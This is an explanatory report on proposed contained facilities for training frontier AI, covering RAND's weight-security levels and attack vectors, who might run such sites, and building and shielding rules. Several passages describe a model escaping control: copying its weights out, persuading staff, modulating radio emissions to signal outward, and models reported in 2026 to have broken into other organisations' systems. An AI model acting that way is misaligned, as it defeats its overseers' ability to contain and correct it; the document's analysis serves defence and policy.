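# Contained facilities for training powerful AI: buildings, staff and internal safety departments

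## What a contained training facility is and what it has to guard against

A contained training facility is a proposed kind of site for building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The controlled site has guarded buildings and a computer network cut off from the internet. The staff are vetted, meaning that the operator checks their backgrounds and conduct. An internal safety department, separate from the team that trains the model, tests the model and can delay or halt the work. Versions of the idea come from security engineers who fear foreign spies, AI researchers who fear that a model will one day act against its makers, and policy scholars who want governments to know where the largest models are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies bring the largest training runs together at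 facilities with extensive security controls. These groups often use the same words for different aims, and a site that serves one aim well can serve another badly.

### Training clusters, weights and checkpoints

A language model starts as a program full of random numbers, called weights. During training, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The largest training runs take months and need a training cluster, which is many AI chips wired together to work on one model. Because chips fail and runs go wrong, developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, usually weaker than the finished one, so the facility holds something worth stealing long before training ends.

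Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, which costs very little compared with training it. Most later proposals draw on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $78 million would buy a thief more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but the report suggests that they might be able to infer it from the weights.

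Theft is also hard to undo. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can strip out the safety training a developer added before release. The developer then has no say over who uses the model or for what.

Model weights are easier to protect because they are large. A leading model in 2024 took up terabytes, which makes copying slow and easier for monitoring systems to detect. Ideas are much harder to guard. Thiergart observed that a valuable algorithmic secret can be a few lines of code, and RAND made a similar point about architecture, which an engineer can memorize and take out of the building. A facility whose staff go home in the evening can therefore hope to protect its weights far better than its methods.

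### Security, containment and alignment

Security protects the weights, code and training data from people who have no right to access them, and from people who may use them but may not take them away. Containment keeps the model and the effects of its actions inside a boundary the operators choose. Alignment is a property of the model itself. An aligned model pursues what its operators intend, regardless of the safeguards around it.

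A facility can prevent any one of theft, escape and misalignment while failing to prevent the others. A thief can steal a perfectly aligned model and retrain it for another purpose. A model in a building that no spy can enter may still copy itself to machines it has no permission to use. A model that never leaves the facility can still be badly misaligned, which matters when its operators decide to release it or trust its research.

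The measures overlap more than the aims do. A hardware limit on how much data per second can leave the room where the weights are stored will slow both a spy and a model trying to copy itself out. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) rely on this overlap in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements from a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force. They class a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct form of insider threat, but expect defences against hostile states to address much of that threat, and they leave measures specific to such models to later versions.

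The comparison with a human insider is a reasonable place to start, but it is limited because an operator can't keep the model away from the weights as it could a suspect employee. The model is the weights, and to be useful it has to run on the facility's chips, read its data and write code for its researchers. Staff also read what it writes, so it could persuade them even without a network connection.

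Thiergart thinks that no system specification can hold a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) indefinitely, but that strong containment can gain time by stopping a model from copying itself out or immediately taking over the data centre. She gave this judgement in a talk, without proof. A narrow enough channel might hold longer than she expects, or a capable enough model might need so small an opening that the operators gain almost no time. Any extra time is useful only if someone spends it finding out whether the model is aligned, or fixing it if it isn't.

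### From the boxed oracle to the guarded data centre

Researchers studied how to contain powerful AI years before there was much need to. "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then all at Oxford, examines ways to control an "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. These range from physical isolation to shaping the system's motives. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people questioning it. "Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" (2017), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, is more practical. It focuses on the software container, or sandbox, in which researchers could study an intelligent program while guarding against information leaks, manipulation of staff and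 cyberattacks launched from inside.

In both papers the adversary is the AI, whereas in RAND's 2024 report it is a person trying to steal the model's weights. The report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. It leaves out corruption of the training data, protection of the model's integrity and misuse through legitimate access.

They also assumed that a leading model must be available online to paying customers, which rules out cutting it off entirely. Thiergart and colleagues instead consider an AI company close to automating its own research, where the model is worth more doing research inside the company than serving the public. If customers never use a model, its operators can put it behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside world. This assumption does much to make a fully isolated facility look practical, so the proposal is somewhat less convincing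 for any company that still depends on income from serving its best model to the public.

### Five dangers

The danger RAND studied most closely is theft by outsiders, in which hackers, criminals or a foreign intelligence service copy the weights or the secrets behind them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, reports, for example, that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

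Betrayal by insiders comes from people with authorised access. Thiergart's example is an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Insiders need not be senior. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic, who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a credential for sending requests to a model). They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This route stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it learned about it from an outside tip, which should worry anyone running a facility that depends on its own monitoring.

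Sabotage and physical attack aim to spoil or destroy the work rather than copy it, as theft does. An attacker might poison the training data, tamper with the hardware or break in by force. Thiergart argues that American models would still need guarding if Chinese developers caught up and published their own weights, contrary to a common objection. Her reasoning is that a country that has caught up has less to steal but more to gain from slowing its rival down, especially once AI systems do most of the research on their successors and a delay of weeks could leave the rival permanently behind. The argument depends on progress becoming that fast, which she presents as a possibility, and she admits that nobody knows how long a sabotaged project would have to recover.

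Unauthorised action by the model is anything it does beyond what its operators allowed. It could move its own weights out of the facility, corrupt the research it helps with, or break into other organisations' systems, as models at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

The facility also has to guard against misuse by its own leaders. Even if nothing leaves the building, the executives or officials in charge could use a powerful model for purposes that are illegal or that the public or their own staff would reject, such as spying on opponents or gaining power that nobody granted them.

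The three parts of the proposal act on these dangers very unevenly.

| Danger | Controlled site | Vetted staff | Internal safety department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | Main defence: guards, isolated network, limits on outgoing data | Makes it harder to bribe, blackmail or plant someone | Indirect: can insist on stronger protection before training goes ahead |
| Betrayal by insiders | Limits what one person can reach or carry out | Main defence: vetting, monitoring, a second person present for sensitive actions | Indirect; its own staff are insiders too |
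| Sabotage or physical attack | Main defence against break-ins and tampered hardware | Screens out some saboteurs | Testing may reveal a corrupted model |
| Unauthorised action by the model | Bounds what the model can reach | Staff can notice odd behaviour, but the model can mislead them | Main defence inside the walls: tests the model and can stop the run |
| Misuse by the leaders | Almost none: the leaders control the gates | Weak: staff may refuse or report, but the leaders hire and dismiss them | The only part with a real chance, and only if the leaders cannot overrule it |

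Physical security does little to prevent misuse by a facility's leaders, because they decide who gets in. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues unintentionally illustrates this. It adapts American government rules for buildings that hold secret intelligence, and it puts the company's Chief Security Officer, or a site security manager, in charge of accrediting the facility. That may work well enough for keeping spies out, but it offers no protection against a chief executive who employs the officer. The secrecy that hinders foreign intelligence services also keeps journalists, regulators and courts from seeing what goes on inside. Belfield proposes changing who the leaders are. He argues that a project shared among allied states would be less prone to misuse than one that a large company or a single state runs alone. He may be right, but that depends on politics rather than on the design of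 the building.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's report remains the common reference for the two dangers that involve stealing weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at AI companies and experts on insider threats, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They found a real-world precedent for the vast majority. They kept each of the others only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several testified that it had happened in secret.

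| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw unknown to the vendor (a "zero-day") |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding another, less protected copy of the weights |
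| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Using a model's answers to train an imitation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from the equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising equipment before it arrives |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired |

Guards and locks help directly against the seven physical vectors, and vetting against the five that involve recruiting or pressuring people, though RAND notes that insiders can contribute to attacks in many of the other categories. Most of the list has to be handled through network design, software and purchasing. RAND also warns that spending more on one category does not make up for a gap in another. Even with strong physical security, the weights are exposed if a researcher keeps a spare copy on a laptop.

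The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind their operations, from amateurs (OC1, for "operational capacity") to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). They then scored how likely one operation from each class would be to carry out each vector against an average technology company with only basic security. For example, according to RAND's announcement of the report, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but open to one or both of the stronger ones, so a company that plans only for criminals will miss them.

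The scores are rounded expert judgements, and the experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers a contained facility is meant to stop. RAND thought it was more likely to have underestimated the threat than overestimated it, because many of the national security specialists it consulted said that the public never hears about the great majority of such operations.

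Each attacker class has a matching Security Level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a system needs to withstand it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs | No set number |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; guarded data centres | No set number |
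| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access; interfaces that make copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output; chips that protect the weights during use | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | 8 |

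RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3 up. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, so a developer at that level has little protection against its own staff. RAND also uses weaker wording for SL5. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation can also draw on a state's infrastructure and on access that the state has built up over decades. RAND expects only a handful of such operations, whereas a leading state can mount more than 100 a year at the level below. RAND adds that budgets understate the threat, because a state that has already paid for its tools can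 reuse them at little extra cost.

Experts disagree about whether any site could hold out against that. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others called so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

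RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not currently possible. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running models that have already finished training. These facilities would need fixed software, limited connectivity and little physical access. Training is much less suited to those conditions because researchers constantly change the code and bring in new data.

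Even a genuine SL5 rating would cover only part of what a contained facility has to guard against, because the scale measures resistance to people who want to steal weights. Some of the same safeguards will hinder a saboteur or a disobedient model, but the rating does not test for either, and it has no bearing on what the owners do with the model.

### The level that developers meet today

No developer has published an independent audit against the RAND scale, so every public figure is an estimate. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures and some well behind. By 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, but it cited no assessment. It noted that Anthropic had described one measure from the SL4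 list, a rule that only approved programs may run. It also noted that Anthropic had limited outgoing data, but through its network controls, not the hardware enforcement that SL4 requires.

The latest estimate is slightly lower than that essay's. The Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the newspaper relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify the account. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, a summary for the Hindustan Times, offers some support by quoting Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had conceded in an August 2026 risk report that its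 protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe that any leading developer had reached the required level. This admission is consistent with the anonymous assessments and probably deserves more weight than they do, because it was against the company's interest.

So Belfield's flat statement is no longer accurate, but progress since then has been modest. The best-known developers appear to have moved from clearly below SL3 to somewhere around its threshold. Fully reaching SL3 looks manageable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 of the more feasible attack vectors, designed for companies to put in place within six to twelve months. Getting from SL3 to SL5 is much harder. Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for 2028 or 2029, and they stress that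 buildings and hardware need years of planning. Rosen expects that even protection against a capable state would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, and that these changes could slow model development.

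## Choosing who runs the facility: a company, a government or several states

No company that trains the largest models has shown that it fully meets even SL3, which is less security than a site needs to withstand a foreign state. Some proposals would have these companies strengthen their own sites. Others would have a government run the facility, or several states run it jointly. The choice of operator affects who owns the chips, guards them, employs the people who test the model and can order a stop.

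### Sites run by a company

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started in March 2025, would leave the developer in charge of the facility. A core team of engineers and security strategists leads about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from the leading AI companies, government specialists and firms that rent out space in data centres. Senior security figures from the industry advise on direction. In their draft of the standard, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but note that being listed does not imply endorsement. So some of the people who would have to carry out the standard helped to shape it, but their involvement doesn't commit their employers to adopting it.

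The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company would plan its buildings and order its secure hardware years ahead, but accept the slower working habits only once it thought its models needed them. It would own the chips, hire the guards and safety staff, and decide for itself when to stop.

Delaying top-level security spares researchers the burden for as long as possible, but the company has to see the need six months in advance. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. If someone stole the weights during those six months, tightening security afterwards would not recover them.

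*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, also proposes creating an option that nobody has to use yet. Unlike the Task Force, Nevo wants the US government to own the full-scale sites. He gives two reasons why companies will spend too little on security if left alone. First, a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that don't.

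Nevo's programme would run for two to three years under the White House. Federal agencies would begin with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch. The pilots could also take in a model that turned out, after training, to need much stronger protection. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships would operate them, roughly as with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The Defense Department would handle physical security. Every quarter the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the Central Intelligence Agency would lead mock attacks on important AI systems, including some that start with an employee's login. Nevo is much less specific about the models themselves, and names nobody to test their behaviour or to stop a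 training run.

### Sites owned or guarded by a government

Samuel Hammond made an early case for government ownership in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He would sort AI work into three tiers, like those for biological laboratories. Companies could do low-risk work freely, which covers nearly all existing products. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, they would disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. They could do the riskiest training runs only in government-owned, air-gapped data centres, which the Department of Energy could oversee. Company researchers would still do much of the work under the supervision of officials, and the government would compel the companies to cooperate.

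Hammond wants the government to train models well beyond what companies can afford, and to train some to misbehave on purpose, so that researchers learn about the dangers years before such models become commercial. He does not want to slow AI down. He accepts that this work might produce a superintelligence, and would prefer to find out under controlled conditions. His proposal depends on containment more than any of the others, because the government would be building the most dangerous models early. The risk would not be worth taking if Thiergart is right that no specification can contain a superintelligence indefinitely.

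His budget also now looks too small. He thought several billion dollars would buy an early look at what was coming, but a year later Belfield estimated that a leading training cluster in 2030 would need hundreds of billions in investment. A government that wanted to stay years ahead of the companies would have to outspend them at that scale.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts costs of that size. He expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

 

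"IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), presents a government takeover mainly as a forecast. It predicts that Washington will grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. The arrangement would be something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the military would probably not employ the researchers directly. Cloud providers, AI companies and the government would form a joint venture, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. The government would protect the data centres, and its chain of command would make the hardest decisions, such as whether to delay the next training run for three months because the safety test results are ambiguous.

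### Sites and rules shared by several states

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility for the whole world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. An international treaty would give the consortium a monopoly on advanced AI, and member states would ban large training runs everywhere else. They would enforce the ban through cloud providers, which already track how much computing their customers use, and later through controls on chip sales. The facility would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. *Taking control* (2023), which also describes the consortium, adds security clearances and regular tests for vulnerabilities.

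The consortium's first task would be to build models about as capable as existing ones but provably safe. If it failed, it would stop building until new evidence or a breakthrough justified a restart. No other proposal for running a site makes stopping the default. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how member states would vote on whether a model had passed, and they do not discuss the politics of a worldwide ban. The ban would also have been severe, since they suggest limiting training to 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That is about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling to the public.

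Belfield compares four institutions, three of which leave companies running their own sites:

- Domestic regulation would make companies notify the government before a large training run and, in time, obtain its approval.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would check that countries enforced such rules.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would deny advanced chips to countries without a certified regime.
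- A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would carry out the largest training runs itself.

He compares the partnership with the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share costs and receive limited access. The clusters would be in the United States, American security agencies would protect them, and the US government would make the main decisions after consulting its partners.

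A state can gain the power to stop a training run without owning the site. Belfield describes chips that would start a large run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, which would give each of them a veto. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) develop a related idea, an extra processor on each AI chip that can prove how the chip is used. Two rival blocs could each supply one, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough for this, and note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. Such chips could enforce an agreement about training, but the model's weights would still need a guarded building. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions a legal route, "golden shares" that would let governments veto a company's decisions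 when public safety is at risk.

| Proposal | Owns the chips | Guards the site | Employs the safety staff | Can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force (Thiergart and colleagues) | Company | Company | Company | Company's leaders |
| National sprint (Nevo) | US government | Defense Department, with intelligence agencies | Not specified | Not specified |
| Manhattan Project for AI safety (Hammond) | US government, for the riskiest runs | Not specified; Energy Department could oversee | Companies, with outside scientists | Project officials, by implication |
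| The Project (Aschenbrenner) | Joint venture, by implication | US government | Not specified | Government chain of command |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Governments and companies jointly | US security agencies | Not specified | Mainly the US government |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Consortium | Consortium | Consortium | Consortium; member states stop runs elsewhere |

The proposals describe guards in far more detail than safety staff. Aschenbrenner concedes that almost no one has worked out how checks and balances would work in a government project. This is a serious gap, because a safety department that reports to the official in charge of winning an AI race may have no more freedom than one that reports to a chief executive.

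### Whether only a state can keep out another state

The main argument for state control is security. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot protect its model weights once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. Belfield notes that an American company cannot simply copy the government's vetting, because it cannot legally turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it to. He also expects companies to avoid security levels SL4 and SL5, because the restrictions would drive away staff and slow research, unless the government requires all of them to reach those levels and helps them do so. Even Thiergart and colleagues, who are writing for companies, leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough.

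This is good evidence that companies need a government's help, but much weaker evidence that a government should own or command the facility. Nevo suggests changing employment law to allow stricter screening of AI staff, and cites the American nuclear regulator as a precedent. Private companies run many American nuclear plants under that regulator's security rules. A government could similarly leave an AI company in charge of the facility while vetting its staff, warning it of attacks and testing its defences.

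State control doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that secrets can be kept, since the military concealed its nature from 1942 to 1946 while employing as many as 130,000 people. But the military hid the work from Congress and the vice president more successfully than from the Soviet Union. Belfield notes that several people inside the project spied for the Soviets, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship.

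### Concentration of power

A government that owns the only facility for the most powerful AI could use it against its own citizens. Belfield warns that a national project could help its leaders undermine democracy, and ranks it as more prone to misuse than a private or allied project. Aschenbrenner thinks private control is more dangerous. He argues that a chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He adds that the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed at their first test. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) also fears private control and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

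Aschenbrenner weakens his own reply in a note, where he says the chief executive would not need employees to cooperate in a coup because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would apply to a president. If AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, few people remain who could refuse an illegal order, and one of the main restraints he relies on disappears. Courts and legislatures would still exist, but they depend on other people to carry out their decisions.

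Belfield's answer is to bring in allies and companies, which would have to know roughly what the project was doing and could leave if they objected. The threat to leave is strong before the cluster is built, because allied countries make much of the equipment and many of the chips. It is weaker afterwards, because a departing ally could not take its share of the cluster out of an American building under American guard. The ally could still withhold the next generation of chips, which might matter if models still needed ever larger clusters. The partnership would therefore restrain Washington somewhat, though less than one might expect of a joint project.

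The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would spread authority across more states, but it would also remove every competitor. If one faction captured it, nobody else would have a comparable model to resist with. Several private companies check one another, and a government can still restrain them. This is a good reason to prefer company-run sites under strong public rules, as long as no company becomes too powerful for its government to control. Aschenbrenner expects that to happen soon, and his case for a state project is much stronger if he is right.

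### Secrecy, racing and slower research

Secrecy can lead governments into bad decisions as well as hide misuse. Belfield blames it in part for Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He recommends open internal debate, protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts. Aschenbrenner agrees that Congress should not be left uninformed again, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Such measures would help if the overseers had enough access and technical knowledge to challenge what officials told them.

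A national project might also speed up the race it was meant to win. Rival states could treat it as a weapons programme and respond with a faster project of their own, or with threats and sabotage. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, opposed a "Manhattan Project for AGI" in a March 2025 article listed by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar warning in The Economist that month, according to the Center's *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (2025). Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

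Aschenbrenner replies that the race will happen anyway, and that merging the Western companies would give them enough of a lead to pause when safety requires it. He would also offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Yet he imagines officials who want to delay a training run and then hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Their government would feel the same pressure to continue as a company does now. Belfield thinks an allied project could reassure rivals better, because a training run would be harder to hide and the project could share edited risk assessments with them. This would calm a rival that feared a surprise, but probably not one that objected to American dominance.

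Tight security would also slow the research. Belfield describes government secure rooms as cramped and windowless, with no personal devices and often no ordinary messaging software. Large state projects are also prone to delays, and he admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for them. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single institution might make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different approaches. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure. They accept slower progress towards more powerful models because the ban would hold everyone else back too. Without a ban, others could train the most dangerous models elsewhere while the facility worked slowly and carefully.

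### Government programmes in late 2026

As of October 2026, a limited search had found no government programme for training the most powerful models on secured sites. The nearest American effort is the Genesis Mission, a scientific research programme. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated). *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the chipmaker is supporting seven more computing systems at the Argonne and Los Alamos laboratories under an expansion of that work.

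The department is also converting a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky into a data centre and gas complex, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Federal land may make it easier to build a guarded site later, but a data centre there would count as a contained facility only if it also had isolation, vetting and the authority to stop work.

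The US government's other steps in the autumn of 2026 left the companies in charge of training. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Days later President Trump announced Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civic and religious groups, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп оголосив про створення у США Сил суперінтелекту*. Its four leaders, who include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, report to the president and his chief of staff. Aschenbrenner was roughly right about when national security officials would become involved, but they have not taken over training models.

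## Building the site: zones, shielding, hardware checks and defence against attack

The facility's operator has to start with the building, which takes years to plan. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

### The American rules for secret rooms

Officials call such a room a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. The Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive that builders know as ICD 705, holds every intelligence agency to the same physical and technical requirements. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's manual, *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), gives the details, down to the spacing of screws.

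The rules are mainly meant to stop spies from seeing, overhearing or electronically picking up secrets, and to detect anyone who breaks in. If staff lock secrets in safes, or the room already has an outer layer of security, the manual suggests an ordinary wall of three layers of gypsum board on studs with sound-absorbing fill. If secrets are left out and there is no outer layer, the builder adds steel mesh or plywood. For facilities abroad, the manual relies on these stronger walls to resist forced entry for five minutes. At home, guards also have five minutes to answer an alarm from a room where secrets are left out and there is no outer layer, so the wall only has to delay an intruder until they arrive.

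### From the fence to the server hall

The first step is to choose a site with room for several outer layers of security. Under the American rules, a fence with a controlled gate counts as one layer, and so does a military base with its own response force. Each layer gives guards another chance to notice intruders before any of them reach the secrets.

Thiergart and colleagues divide the interior into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is a hardened area where staff may store or process protected information, and any machine with a network path to that information must be in one. A Black Zone has no such path, so it could hold a reception desk or a canteen. Both types can be in the same building, and a company can have Red Zones in several cities.

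The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must be shielded and must not open. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind an authorised person. Alarm sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and all equipment is connected by cable.

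Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the zone has closed storage, and within 5 minutes if it has open storage, where secrets are kept outside locked containers. A training cluster almost certainly counts as open storage, because the weights are on running servers. The intelligence manual allows 15 minutes even for open storage if the site has an outer layer of security. An AI company would be unwise to use that allowance, since a thief might need only a few minutes to pull out a drive.

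| Measure | What it stops | What it cannot stop | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer layers | Intruders approaching unseen | Drones, or anyone with a valid pass | Guards first meet an intruder at the inner wall |
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Quiet entry and eavesdropping | Explosives, or staff who carry secrets out | Visible damage, if someone looks for it |
| Interlocking doors | Tailgating and shared passes | An authorised person with bad intentions | Entry logs don't match the people inside |
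| Alarms | Unnoticed entry into an empty area | An intruder who finishes before guards arrive | Guards respond late in drills |
| Wireless ban | Phones and other ordinary transmitters | Signals that wired equipment emits by accident | A radio sweep finds a transmitter |

Thiergart and colleagues apply only part of ICD 705, and how much they apply depends on what the operator fears. An operator worried only about stolen weights and cryptographic keys needs fewer of its protections than one who also fears sabotage, a disobedient model or the theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, protects research ideas but not weights, so the researchers' office needs thicker walls than an empty server hall.

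### Radio emissions and shielding

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio waves because the current in its wires changes whenever a circuit switches, and a changing current radiates. The pattern of these waves depends partly on the data being processed. The equipment's power use also varies with its work, so someone measuring the supply cable outside the building may learn something about the computation. The US government calls this problem, and the measures against it, TEMPEST.

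An eavesdropper would have little hope of collecting the weights this way, because a leak of one bit per second would take about 250,000 years to carry a single terabyte. But the same leak would carry a 256-bit cryptographic key in just over four minutes, and that key might unlock an encrypted copy of the weights that the thief had obtained elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that an advanced model could deliberately vary its emissions to send messages out. They don't demonstrate this, but an air gap alone would not prevent it.

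A shield is a closed metal enclosure that reflects most of the radio energy and absorbs much of the rest. Because waves escape through gaps, builders must take particular care with door seals, vents and cable entries. They also condition the power supply so it carries no useful pattern outside.

The draft requires shielding around the Red Zone and again around each rack of equipment that handles protected weights. The racks must provide 100 decibels (dB) of attenuation at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Decibels are a logarithmic measure:

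attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with it)

For 100 dB, the logarithm equals 10, so the shield cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10¹⁰, or ten billion. In open space, signal power falls with the square of distance, so this has about the same effect as moving the eavesdropper's antenna 100,000 times farther away.

That is stricter than the usual American practice, in which a certified specialist decides whether each SCIF needs shielding at all. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the racks need the full 100 dB. The operator should settle this before construction because retrofitting costs significantly more, according to the Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). Builders may also need help with the specifications. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*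 (In Compliance Magazine) describes growing confusion in the industry about what such rooms must achieve.

Shielding failures set off no alarm. If a door seal wears out, for example, the operator can find the signal leak only by putting a transmitter on one side of the barrier and a receiver on the other. Someone has to repeat this test for as long as the site is in use.

### Rules for rooms on a site that draws hundreds of megawatts

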